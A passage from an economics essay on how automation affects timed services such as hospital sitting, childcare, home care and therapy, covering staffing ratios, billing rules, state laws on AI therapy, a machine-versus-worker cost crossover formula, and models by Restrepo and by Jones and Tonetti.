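Even if people want human service, many may be unable to buy much of it. McGurk and Khachaturov expect AI to concentrate income among the owners of AI systems, leaving fewer ordinary people able to buy a premium service. They conclude that verified human work could sell at high prices and still support few workers. They also doubt that the women and migrants who do much care work would receive the premium. Rich buyers might not make up the difference. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but leaves most of his wealth in Meta shares, where it keeps growing. Imas, however, expects rich people to spend more once investments return less.

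Wages and working hours limit how much one-to-one service people can buy. Suppose a client and a carer earn the same hourly wage, and the carer spends half of each paid hour with clients. One hour of company then costs the client two hours' pay, before tax and any profit for the agency. At Bradford Council's rate, a worker who stayed awake for nine hours every night would cost about £76,000 a year. More spending can't remove the limit for a whole society either, because each worker has only so many hours.

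Factories displaced much of the work of many skilled artisans by making similar goods at lower cost, so a preference for human work may not protect service jobs from automation. Imas replies that most households were then too poor to pay extra for handmade things, and that they may return to human makers once basic goods are cheap. This could happen, but only if incomes rise broadly enough for ordinary households to pay for other people's time.

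In care, the person who wants company is often not the one who pays. Gaylord, the Connecticut hospital, chose to use cameras, and some patients objected. Similarly, an English council that buys care for an elderly client decides how many hours to fund. Public opposition to automated care could make hospitals and councils keep employing people, but only if voters accept the cost.

### A person for part of the hour

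Customers can prefer a person without needing one for the whole hour. Imas gave Patel the example of a doctor whose work is all automated except telling patients the diagnosis and offering support. If patients would pay more to have a human do that, Imas counts the job as relational. Patients get the human contact that matters to them, and the doctor can see many more patients in a day.

People also seem to draw moral lines around tasks rather than whole jobs. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals where they did and didn't use generative AI. One academic was happy for it to supply key points for a lecture but not to write the lecture, because that "wouldn't be my contribution". A client could accept software that plans a therapy session and still insist on a human therapist.

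Suppose the eight patients on the ward who need watching through a ten-hour night also want half an hour of company each. The table leaves out physical help, which would still need staff in every case.

| Arrangement | Worker-hours of watching | Extra worker-hours of company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sitter per patient | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| One technician watches all eight on camera, and a worker visits each for half an hour | 10 | 4 | 14 |
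| A machine does the watching, and a worker visits each for half an hour | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A machine does the watching, one patient has company all night, and a worker visits the other seven for half an hour | 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

With half-hour visits, every patient gets human company and the hospital still uses 83% to 95% fewer worker-hours than with individual sitters. One patient who wants somebody there all night takes ten worker-hours, nearly three times as many as the other seven patients combined.

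Services differ in how far they can reduce the human time spent on each customer. Half an hour of live playing followed by a recording would disappoint most concertgoers, and a therapist who left after ten minutes would probably lose the client. But parents who want a human in charge of their child can share that person with other families, as they already do in nurseries.

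## Staffing ratios and payment by the minute

Nurseries already let several families share one carer, but the law limits how many children each adult may look after. Such a limit fixes the worker-hours a service needs, whatever machines can do. How customers pay determines who benefits when a service needs fewer hours.

Suppose a care home with 100 residents uses 348 staff hours a day, at $30 an hour. Monitoring equipment that rents for $500 a day would let it provide the same care with 25% fewer hours. The table compares the home's daily finances under three arrangements, each bringing in $12,528 a day before the equipment arrives.

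| Arrangement | Income | Wages | Equipment | Surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, before the equipment | $12,528 | $10,440 | $0 | $2,088 | |
| $36 per staff hour | $9,396 | $7,830 | $500 | $1,066 | −$1,022 |
| $125.28 per resident | $12,528 | $7,830 | $500 | $4,198 | +$2,110 |
| $125.28 per resident, with a legal minimum of 3.48 staff hours each | $12,528 | $10,440 | $500 | $1,588 | −$500 |

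A home that bills by the hour loses money when it needs fewer hours, and the payer saves $3,132. A home that receives a fixed sum per resident keeps the whole saving. A legal staffing minimum removes the saving, so the home would buy the equipment only to improve care or make the work easier.

### Adults per child

English law requires one adult for every three children under two. In September 2023, the government changed the minimum for two-year-olds from one adult for every four children to one for every five. The Department for Education's *Childcare regulatory changes government consultation response* pointed out that Scotland already allowed one adult for every five and that many comparable countries had looser rules than England. American states set their own ratios, which Dow's *The Price of Parenthood* (2025) collected from old state regulations.

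| Rule | Children per adult | Worker-hours per child-hour |
|---|---|---|
| England, under two | 3 | 0.33 |
| England, two-year-olds, until September 2023 | 4 | 0.25 |
| England since then, and Scotland, two-year-olds | 5 | 0.20 |
| Strictest US state in Dow's data, under three | 3 | 0.33 |
| Average in Dow's data, under three | 5 | 0.20 |
| Loosest US state in Dow's data, under three | 7 | 0.14 |

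Looser ratios should make childcare cheaper. Going from four children per adult to five cuts staff time per child by 20%, so if wages are 60% of a nursery's costs, total costs fall by 12%. The Cato Institute, which generally favours deregulation, cites a similar estimate by Diana Thomas and Devon Gorry, who found that allowing one more child per worker lowers prices at American childcare centres by 9% to 20%, though by only 2% to 5% for four-year-olds.

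Other studies find much smaller effects. Dow looked at limits on the number of children in a room, which averaged 16, and found that allowing one more child lowered the weekly price by $1.05, or 0.64%. A larger group usually needs more staff, so this effect should be smaller than the effect of loosening the staffing ratio. The estimate also rests mainly on rule changes in two states, Nevada and Vermont. Blau (2007), in *Unintended Consequences of Child Care Regulations*, compared rules for different age groups and jobs within the same state, and found that stricter rules had little or no effect on price or quality.

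Blau's result and the work that Cato cites agree more closely about quality, since both find that stricter ratios do little to improve what researchers can observe. But the studies compare centres within the range of existing rules, so they can't show that ratios are useless, or what would happen with one adult and a set of cameras for every fifteen toddlers.

Ratios do seem to protect some jobs. Dow found that childcare employment fell after states loosened their rules, while the remaining workers earned more.

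Providers don't always use looser ratios when the law allows them. Before England changed its ratio, 70% of nurseries and other group settings with two-year-olds said they were unlikely to change their provision, according to Nursery World, most often because they thought it would compromise quality. The *Pulse Survey of Childcare and Early Years Providers* (2024) found that by November 2023, 37% of nurseries and other group providers and 23% of school-based ones had adopted the looser ratio or planned to. That was more than the government's earlier survey had suggested, but most providers still chose to employ more people than the law required. Only 20% of invited providers answered the later survey.

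Nurseries that did adopt the new ratio stood to gain, because the government pays for funded places by the child. The average rate for a two-year-old in 2024–25 was £8.28 an hour, so an adult brought in £33.12 with four children and £41.40 with five. For children under two, the rate was £11.22, or £33.66 for an adult with three. At the old ratios, income per adult was almost the same for both age groups, which suggests that the government set its rates with those ratios in mind. It could therefore take back the gain by lowering the rate for two-year-olds. The nursery trade body NDNA urged the government to base funding on the ratios that nurseries actually use.

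### Nurses per patient and hours per resident

California requires hospitals to have at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards, and one for every two in intensive care. A general ward with 30 patients needs six nurses at all times, or 4.8 nursing hours per patient per day. If AI note-taking freed a tenth of each nurse's shift, the nurses could spend longer with patients, but the ward would still need six of them, so the hospital couldn't use the time saved to cut its payroll.

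Nurse staffing ratios don't usually cover sitters, which may be one reason American hospitals have moved quickly to cut sitters' hours by using cameras.

The US federal government came close to setting minimum staffing hours for nursing homes. A May 2024 rule would have required 3.48 hours of nursing staff time per resident per day, including at least 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides. That averages one worker for every 6.9 residents over day and night. Homes would also have needed a registered nurse on site around the clock. The government planned to phase in these requirements between 2026 and 2029.

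None of the federal minimum staffing standards for nursing homes took effect. According to the repeal notice in the Federal Register (2025), two federal district courts struck down the main provisions, and in July 2025 Congress barred the government from enforcing the standards until 30 September 2034. The government then repealed them, effective 2 February 2026. The older requirement to have a registered nurse on duty for at least eight consecutive hours a day has returned, and many states still have their own minimums.

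The notice estimates that the repeal will save an average of $5.5 billion a year, or 3% to 4% of the industry's revenue. It also expects the repeal to cost Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, $326 million a year, presumably because homes with more nurses send fewer residents to hospital. The government's main reasons were that homes couldn't find enough staff, that rural and tribal homes might close, and that it had misread its legal powers. It didn't argue that technology had made the hours unnecessary.

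The repeal still matters for automation. If a sensor replaces a night aide's rounds, a nursing home can now employ fewer aides without breaching a federal minimum for staffing hours, although it must still have enough staff to meet residents' needs. Whether the home keeps the savings depends on who pays for care. The government had assumed that homes would cover the cost of the extra staff the rule required by accepting lower profits, cutting other spending or charging more. If they passed on the whole cost, Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, would pay 67% of it and Medicare 11%. Savings from automation could reach payers in the same way, but only if public insurers lowered their rates.

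### Billing by time

American insurers pay for one-to-one psychotherapy through billing codes that define a session by its length. The three main codes cover 16 to 37 minutes, 38 to 52 minutes, and 53 minutes or more. Only the time a therapist spends with the patient counts. A therapist who uses AI to achieve as much in 30 minutes as in an hour must bill for the shortest session, so the savings go to the insurer.

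Therapists gain from software that shortens the work around a session, because nobody pays them separately for that work. Suppose a therapist works 35 hours a week and spends 24 minutes on notes and administration for each hour-long session, which leaves room for 25 sessions. If AI halves the time spent on notes and administration, the therapist can fit in 29 sessions and earn 16% more. Payment by time therefore encourages therapists to raise *u* but gives them no reason to shorten the session. Group therapy has a separate code that therapists bill for each patient, so a larger group brings in more money for the same hour.

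Home care has similar incentives. At Bradford Council's rate of £26.12 an hour, a device that cut an hour-long visit to 40 minutes would reduce the agency's income by £8.71. An agency with a waiting list could sell the spare 20 minutes to another client, but it would earn no more per worker-hour. It would therefore have little reason to pay for the device. The council would get 50% more visits for the same money, but it doesn't usually choose the agency's equipment. An agency paid only for time with clients does gain from route-planning software, because it keeps whatever it saves on travel.

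Not all care is paid for by the minute. Medicare generally pays home-health agencies a set amount for each 30-day period of nursing and therapy at home, and pays by the visit only when there are very few visits, so an agency that needs fewer nurse visits because of remote monitoring can keep the savings. Since 2025, Medicare has also paid clinicians for supplying certain approved digital devices for mental health treatment as part of a patient's therapy. Clinicians still bill the time they spend managing the treatment in 20-minute units, but the payment for the device doesn't depend on time worked.

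Therapy apps can also avoid insurers' billing codes by charging users or employers a subscription. Billing by the minute affects how therapists use AI, but it does little to protect them from competition from companies that don't employ therapists.

### Laws on who may give therapy

Some American states have restricted AI therapy by law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, bans anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, including therapy notes, but they need the client's written consent if the software records or transcribes sessions. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. Each violation can bring a fine of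 up to $10,000.

The law passed both chambers unanimously, according to the state's licensing department, IDFPR (2025). Its purpose clause mentions only protecting clients, but Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025) quotes a statement that the law was also meant to protect the jobs of the state's thousands of mental health workers.

The Act bars AI-generated recommendations and treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional", which implies that therapists may save time by using AI drafts they have checked. The psychologist in the Swedish trial of homework feedback worked this way. If Illinois allows such written feedback, one therapist could serve many more clients even though the law reserves therapy for people.

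Nevada also acted in 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that companies there may not offer AI systems programmed to provide services that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided them. Utah chose a lighter approach that requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. Five more states followed Illinois and Nevada in 2026, as *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* by Becker's Behavioral Health sets out:

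| State | What the law bars | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | AI that delivers mental health services independently | 17 June 2026 |
| Tennessee | AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals | 1 July 2026 |
| Maine | AI therapy without a licensed professional | 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by therapists | 12 August 2026 |
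| Rhode Island | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts, and independent therapeutic decisions by AI | 1 January 2027 |

In *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, Ruder (2026) still counted seven states in November. Tennessee's law is narrower than that title suggests, since it seems to cover only chatbots that claim to be professionals.

California nearly joined them with SB 903, which therapists' associations and a health workers' union supported, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The Senate passed it 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that Newsom thought the restrictions too broad, partly because professionals would have had to approve routine screening results directly. He did sign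 AB 1979, which stops AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed clinicians.

These laws can stop a clinic from replacing its therapists with software, but they are much less able to stop clients from switching to software themselves. Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and general-purpose chatbots usually make no such claim. Yet in the trial by Kuta and colleagues, ChatGPT did about as well as a purpose-built therapy chatbot. Karin Andrea Stephan, who co-founded the chatbot app Earkick, told Newsday that millions of people use these tools and are "not going back". If clients switch to general chatbots, therapists could lose work without anyone breaking the law.

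### When rules give way

Staffing rules are most likely to loosen when workers are scarce or costs are rising. In December 2020, as COVID-19 patients filled California's hospitals, the state let hospitals apply for temporary waivers of its nurse ratios, which allowed an intensive care nurse to look after three patients instead of two. England loosened its childcare ratio during a staffing shortage, and difficulty hiring was also a major justification for repealing the American nursing-home rule. In all three cases, the government allowed more customers per worker without requiring machines to make up the difference.

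Japan has gone further. Since April 2024, private care homes that use monitoring devices and meet other conditions have needed only 0.9 care workers or nurses for every three residents, instead of one. This cuts the legal minimum by at most 10%, and many Japanese homes employ far more people than the minimum. But it sets a precedent for substituting sensors for some staff, which a later government could extend.

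Therapy laws have moved the other way, although therapists are scarce too. One likely reason is that the harm from a ban on AI therapy is harder to see than the expense of a staffing rule. Governments pay for much of the care in nurseries and nursing homes, so officials can estimate in advance how much a staffing rule will add to public spending. A ban keeps things as they are, and the harm falls on people who never get treatment, which no budget records. Therapists also have professional associations that can write and promote bills. If this explanation is right, the bans will come under pressure once public insurers start paying for large amounts of AI therapy elsewhere and can see what they would save.

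### Governments that pay for care

Budgets do not push governments only towards automation. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* estimates what AI would do to public finances in the 27 countries of the European Union. In its main scenario, machines take over a further 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and each newly automated task initially costs 20% less. The result depends on what governments do about services such as health care and education:

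- If they provide as much more as people want when incomes rise and prices change, output grows by 12%, but the deficit widens by nearly 1% of the economy's value added.
- If they keep the amount of services fixed, output grows by 14% and the deficit shrinks by 1.5% of value added.

Rising service costs (Baumol's effect) add less than 0.1 percentage points to the deficit, and almost all the rest of the increase comes from taxes. European governments tax labour more heavily than capital, so they collect a smaller share of national income when machines take over tasks. The deficit widens even if public services automate as fast as the private sector.

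This can set one part of government against another. Suppose a care worker costs a council £20 an hour, of which £6 returns to the national government in taxes, while a machine costs £17, of which £1 returns. The machine saves the council £3 an hour, but if the worker finds no other job, the state as a whole pays £16 an hour after tax instead of £14. If the worker finds another job and pays as much tax there, the state gains £4 an hour. A council with a tight budget would choose the machine either way, while a finance ministry would want to know whether displaced carers were finding work.

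The model leaves out unemployment, so it may understate the reasons for caution. In the model, fiscal pressure also falls if AI raises the productivity of public workers, without replacing them, by more than it raises that of private workers. That gives governments a reason to favour software that lets a carer or teacher serve more people, rather than machines that do the whole job.

Governments would struggle to keep services fixed for long, because richer voters tend to want more of them. In the main scenario, public services could grow by 7.3% without adding to fiscal pressure, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. A government could fill the gap by raising taxes, leaving some people to buy care privately, or getting more customer-hours from each worker. England's 2023 budget combined the last option with more public money. Its childcare reforms would bring spending on free hours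 and early education to more than £8 billion a year by 2027–28, and they let each adult look after one more two-year-old.

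## When a machine's hour becomes cheaper than a worker's

The crossover is the date at which a machine's hour of service costs the buyer no more than a worker's, after allowing for any preference for a person. A council that can choose between a carer at £20 an hour and a machine at £17 has passed it, unless the council would pay more than £3 an hour extra for a person. Most timed services haven't reached the crossover. For some, such as washing a frail person, no machine does the job properly at any price. For others, a machine works but costs too much, and a short calculation can estimate how long that might last.

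### The crossover date

Suppose a machine costs *m* an hour today and a worker costs *w*. If machine costs fall at the rate *d* and wages rise at the rate *g*, then after *t* years the machine costs *m*e⁻ᵈᵗ and the worker costs *w*eᵍᵗ. Some buyers would pay extra for a person. Let *p* be the most they would pay for a person's hour as a multiple of the machine's price, so that *p* is 1 for a buyer with no preference and 1.5 for a buyer who would pay 50% more. The buyer switches when

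*p* × *m*e⁻ᵈᵗ = *w*eᵍᵗ

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*t* = ln(*p* × *m* / *w*) / (*g* + *d*)

Both rates are log rates, so a 3% yearly rise in wages is ln 1.03, or 0.030, and a 15% yearly fall in machine costs is −ln 0.85, or 0.163. If the machine costs £100 an hour and the worker £25, a buyer with no preference between them switches after ln 4 / 0.192 = 7.2 years, when both cost about £31.

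These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows what an hour of night care by machine will cost. The answer depends heavily on the guesses, so the table changes one guess at a time.

| What changes | Years to the crossover |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 |
| Buyers would pay 50% more for a person | 9.3 |
| Wages rise 8% a year, because AI enriches the rest of the economy | 5.8 |
| Wages fall 3% a year, because displaced workers crowd into the job | 10.5 |
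| Machine costs fall 5% a year | 17.1 |
| Machine costs fall 30% a year | 3.6 |
| Each machine-hour needs 15 minutes of a person's help | 8.7 |
| The worker spends only half of paid time with customers | 3.6 |
| The worker serves 12 customers at once | 20.2 |

Even a buyer who would pay ten times the machine's price to have a person do the work switches only 12 years later than a buyer with no preference. The delay is longer if the premium grows as people get richer. If the premium started at 50% and the multiple *p* then grew by 3% a year, as fast as wages, the crossover would come after 11 years instead of 9.3.

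The last two rows follow from *n* and *u*. A carer who spends half the day travelling costs £50 per hour of care, so a machine's cost doesn't have to fall as far to match it. A technician who watches 12 patients costs about £2 per patient-hour, so a machine that costs £100 an hour would have to become 48 times cheaper to compete. Hospitals that replace sitters with cameras therefore cut most of the jobs at once, but make it harder for a machine to undercut the remaining ones.

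The human help a machine needs also gets more expensive as wages rise. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a firm gives a task to AI only if the computing and the hours people spend reviewing and correcting the result cost no more than doing the task by hand. This comparison doesn't include a buyer's preference for a person, which can rule out the switch altogether. Suppose a machine needs 40 minutes of help in every hour from someone paid the same as a carer. That help alone costs two thirds as much as a carer, so a buyer who would pay 50% more for a carer than for a machine never switches, even if the machine is free.

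The formula also assumes that a machine can already do the job to the buyer's standard. If none can, the crossover can't happen until someone invents one, and the rates in the formula don't predict when that will be.

### Why expensive services attract machines

If wages stayed constant, the £100-an-hour machine would take 8.5 years to match the cost of the £25-an-hour worker. It would take 7.2 years if wages grew 3% a year, and 5.8 years if they grew 8%. Even if the machine never got cheaper, wages would reach £100 an hour after 47 years at 3% growth and after 18 years at 8%. Cost disease therefore increases the reward for automating the services it makes more expensive.

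Stagnant services are more exposed to this crossover than progressive ones. Buyers compare the cost of a unit of service, and a worker whose output grows by 2% a year offsets most of a 3% pay rise. If the first worker in the example were like that, the crossover would come after 8.0 years. A sitter's hourly output doesn't grow, so it offsets none of the rise. In Baumol's model this only makes the service more expensive, but once a machine can do the work, it also puts the sitter's job at risk.

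All this depends on pay in care keeping up with pay elsewhere, as Baumol assumed. If displaced office workers move into care jobs instead, pay there falls and the machine becomes cheaper than a worker later, after 10.5 years. So for a given machine, someone who expects mass displacement of office workers should expect slower automation in care than someone who expects wages to rise broadly. A minimum wage would limit this delay, because care pay couldn't fall below it.

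### Restrepo's economy of scarce compute

The formula treats wages and machine costs as given. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what both would eventually be in an economy where AI could in principle do everything. Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

In the model, either people or compute (computing power, including the energy and hardware for physical work) can do any kind of work. For each kind, α is the number of units of compute needed to replace one unit of a person's work. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for all work and that the total stock of compute grows without limit. But compute is scarce at any given moment, and a unit used to monitor a patient can't also be used to design a drug.

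Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing forever unless it gets more and more bottleneck work or that work becomes ever more valuable. Restrepo's suggested examples include producing food and energy, science, logistics and policing. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, without its price rising excessively. Here Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, and the work of judges and academic economists. Childcare and nursing are on neither list, and the boundary depends on what people in the future care about.

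Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, at least alongside people. Comparative advantage doesn't permanently reserve any of it for people. Suppose people alone did the policing while compute did everything else. As compute grew and the number of people didn't, the economy would have more and more of everything except policing, and eventually it would be worth using some compute for policing.

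Supplementary work may never reach this crossover. Suppose an hour of hotel reception takes ten units of compute, and each unit could earn £4 elsewhere. A machine receptionist then costs £40 an hour. If plenty of people are willing to do the job, their pay may settle at £30, and no hotel would spend £40 of compute to save £30. The job stays with people, but their pay can never rise above £40. In the crossover formula, *d* and *g* both fall to zero before the two costs meet.

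Supplementary work is safe, but its pay is capped. Labour's share of income falls towards zero as compute grows, although Restrepo finds that total wages still exceed those of an economy without AI. Otherwise, a group of workers could do better by producing on their own as they did before AI.

Restrepo also treats the "human touch" of a therapist as a matter of cost. A system that knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and matches the best therapists might need vast amounts of compute, so α would be high, but Restrepo doubts that many patients would insist on a person if such a system were available. This amounts to assuming that *p* is large but finite for every buyer, which Restrepo supports with a thought experiment but no data.

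How suddenly automation affects workers' pay depends on whether machines are limited by compute or by know-how. When compute is scarce, automation spreads gradually and pay adjusts smoothly. When know-how is missing, a job changes as soon as somebody finds a method that works, and its pay drops at once when the last task is automated. The crossover formula describes the case where compute is scarce. Washing a frail person is currently limited by know-how, since no machine does it reliably at any price.

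### The reply to Restrepo

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise the model but question most of its premises. They argue that some work can't have a machine equivalent. For example, people watch athletes for human struggle and achievement, which compute can't supply. This matters less for growth than for jobs, since output can grow without limit if machines do enough tasks, even if not all of them.

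They also object that Restrepo treats spending as if it scaled up evenly, so that an economy with twice as much of every kind of work is twice as well off. Lashkari's own work with Comin and Mestieri found that people shift their spending towards health care, entertainment and education as they get richer. If that continues, demand for some timed services would rise faster than income, and the division between bottleneck and supplementary work would change.

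Thompson and colleagues are less sure than Restrepo that workers gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is somewhere in between, and workers could lose as it moves toward full automation. When automation takes over workers' most skilled tasks, their pay has tended to fall. The owners of AI could also gain enough political power to change the distribution of income.

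Their last objection is that Restrepo assumes compute will keep growing. Yearly improvement in microprocessors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, though chips for AI kept improving for longer. They also cite ARC-AGI-2, a test of whether AI can work out rules it hasn't seen before. The best score was 16%, against 62% for the average person, despite a more than thousandfold rise in the cost per task. This example is now out of date, because newer models score much higher.

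Another of their figures is that better algorithms did as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute. That is about a threefold gain each year, which suggests a much faster fall in costs than the 15% in the example above. Timed services that consist of talk should benefit most. A robot that lifts people also needs motors, sensors and a body, which algorithms don't make much cheaper.

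### Tasks as weak links

Restrepo describes the end of the process, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to estimate how long it takes to get there. In their model, the economy's output comes from many tasks that people or machines can do, and plenty of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3 in their main calculations. Every task is then a weak link, and the scarcest one limits total output.

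If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, output would grow by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely good software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of the economy, and if machines did an infinite amount of all of it, output would rise by only about a fifth. These estimates are of one-off gains and exclude any effect of AI on research.

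A firm in the model gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine does it more cheaply than a worker, which is the crossover rule with *p* equal to 1. At the crossover the two cost the same, so the firm saves nothing by switching. The saving grows afterwards because machines keep improving faster than people. In the £100 example, five years after the crossover the machine costs about £14 an hour and the worker about £36. Switching therefore starts to make sense at the crossover date, but the strong pressure to switch comes some years later.

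To work out which tasks machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people still do. They say future work should test this assumption. They justify it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are hard for machines. People need a lot of labour for tasks they are bad at, so machines should take over labour-heavy tasks first.

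This reasoning gives conflicting predictions about care. Watching and washing people take a great deal of labour, which suggests that machines will take them over early. But almost any adult can do them, which by Moravec's paradox suggests that they will be hard to automate. They take so much labour because customers need many hours of care, not because people are bad at the work. Cameras have been used to watch people for years, but robots still can't be trusted to wash them, so neither labour cost nor ease for people is enough to predict which tasks will be automated first.

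Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. According to its answers, machines did about a third of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. From this they calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

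The model's forecasts use two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, or 13% in a newer simulation that Jones presented in May (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026). In this faster case, incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

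Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks might not be automated for at least several decades, including two timed services: running a kindergarten class and "helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night". If people always had to do 5% of tasks, infinite automation of the other 95% would raise output only 3.6-fold. As in Baumol's horn quintet example, growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

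The confused night is a doubtful example, though, because cameras already do the watching part of it at many hospitals.

Jones holds that growth can't speed up until machines do the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. By the same logic, automating part of radiologists' work can raise their pay, because they do much more than read scans. Jones expects pay to fall for Uber drivers, because AI can do the whole job. A timed service made up of one continuous task looks more like driving than radiology.

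### What the critics say

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) responds to Jones and Tonetti's January figures, in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 with σ at 0.5. It accepts their accounting of past growth but doubts the forecast. Coey points out that new ideas in their model improve machines across all tasks in fixed proportions. In reality, whoever removes a bottleneck earns the most, so inventors would focus on bottlenecks. The model also leaves out AI that improves itself, "digital workers" that firms can build as they build machines, and tasks that people and machines do together. Coey admits that suggesting these additions is far easier than modeling them.

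Bottlenecks affect the crossover because they make *d* depend on *g*. If wages rise by 8% a year and the greater reward for automation attracts enough investment to make machine costs fall by 25% a year instead of 15%, the crossover comes after 3.8 years instead of 5.8. However, investment speeds up invention most when engineers already know roughly what to build. Care has been expensive for a long time, yet robots such as Robear never got past the prototype stage.

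Some optimists go further and reject the weak-link forecast. They expect robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. The value of σ would then hardly matter, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy supply rather than human labour. They also note that the data behind the forecast end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of recent AI. Some accept that dementia care might remain human work but argue that growth doesn't need it, which would make it supplementary work in Restrepo's sense.

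The disagreement is mainly about robots. If they learn new physical jobs as readily as language models learned to write, the slow forecast is wrong. Figure's humanoid robots still fail at many simple household chores, so 2030 looks early for automating bodily care.

### Small providers and fixed costs

A machine also costs money before its first hour of work, because somebody has to adapt it to the building, connect it to existing systems, train staff and check that it is safe. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a bakery with five bakers, who spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients. A camera system that did this would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. An industrial bakery with hundreds of bakers could easily justify the expense.

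For a timed service, the date depends on how many hours the provider can spread the setup cost over. Suppose setup costs £100,000 and lasts five years, and the other figures are the same as in the first example. Adding the setup cost per hour to the machine's hourly cost gives the dates in the table.

| Buyer | Hours in five years | Fixed cost per hour | Years to the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
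| Ward with eight patients to watch for ten hours a night | 146,000 | £0.68 | 7.3 |
| Care home with one resident to watch for ten hours a night | 18,250 | £5.48 | 8.2 |
| Client at home who needs one hour a day | 1,825 | £54.79 | 27 |

The machine's running cost hardly matters to the client at home after the first decade or so. The switch has to wait for wage growth to push a carer's wage past £55. The example assumes that the fixed cost never falls and that the client can't share it with anybody.

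Firms can profitably automate much more work when they share a supplier. A 2024 study of computer vision (software that interprets images), summarised by Brookings, found that firms acting alone could profitably automate tasks accounting for 23% of the pay for visual work, or up to 88% if one supplier served each whole industry at competitive prices. That study predates today's general models, which often need much less training for each new job, so the gap has probably narrowed. In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute about 63% of the variation in AI's advantage across visual tasks to scale. They project that 23% of American firms, with 60% of employment, will use computer vision to automate work by 2035, so the adopters would mostly be large.

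Timed services differ in how widely they can spread the fixed cost of automation. A therapy chatbot costs a lot to develop, but the same software serves every user, so a therapist with a tiny practice faces competition from it as soon as a large clinic does. A care robot has to cope with each client's bathroom and stairs, and a driverless taxi needs a mapped city, so some of their fixed costs are local. Childminders, rural home-care agencies and small-town taxi firms may therefore keep their workers for years after the technology works, because nobody can spread those costs over enough hours.

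### When half a machine is cheapest

Buyers can also stop short of full automation. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate its AI should be. Better accuracy saves more labour, but each extra gain costs more than the one before. The firm can therefore use no AI, have AI do part of a task and pay people to finish it, or automate the task fully. In the paper's estimates for computer vision, partial automation is often the cheapest option.

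By one estimate, a small system saves about 80% of the visual labour in a simple yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient is getting out of bed, and a larger one saves 91%. The larger system is twenty times the size and uses four times as much training data. When the software has to tell apart 500 categories, the estimated savings fall to 35% and 75%.

Suppose a sitter who costs £25 an hour spends 90% of the time watching and 10% giving physical help that software can't provide. The system prices below are invented.

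| System | System cost per hour | Labour cost per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £25.00 | £25.00 |
| Saves 80% of watching | £1 | £7.00 | £8.00 |
| Saves 91% of watching | £4 | £4.50 | £8.50 |
| Saves all of it | £15 | £2.50 | £17.50 |

The hospital chooses the cheapest system, which leaves people doing a fifth of the watching and all the physical help. If wages grow until a sitter costs £50 an hour, the 80% system costs £15 in total and the 91% system £13, so the hospital switches to the 91% system. Full automation would become cheapest only above about £137 an hour, unless the best system got cheaper.

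Li and colleagues estimate that firms acting alone could profitably automate about 11% of visual work, measured by pay, mostly through partial automation. They conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. But their model holds wages and the price of computing fixed, so it identifies only the cheapest arrangement at today's prices. As wages rise and computing gets cheaper, the cheapest arrangement keeps shifting towards more automation. Partial automation also removes many jobs. In the hospital example, some human watching remains, but paid time per patient-hour falls by 72%.

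## Which occupations are likely to be automated late

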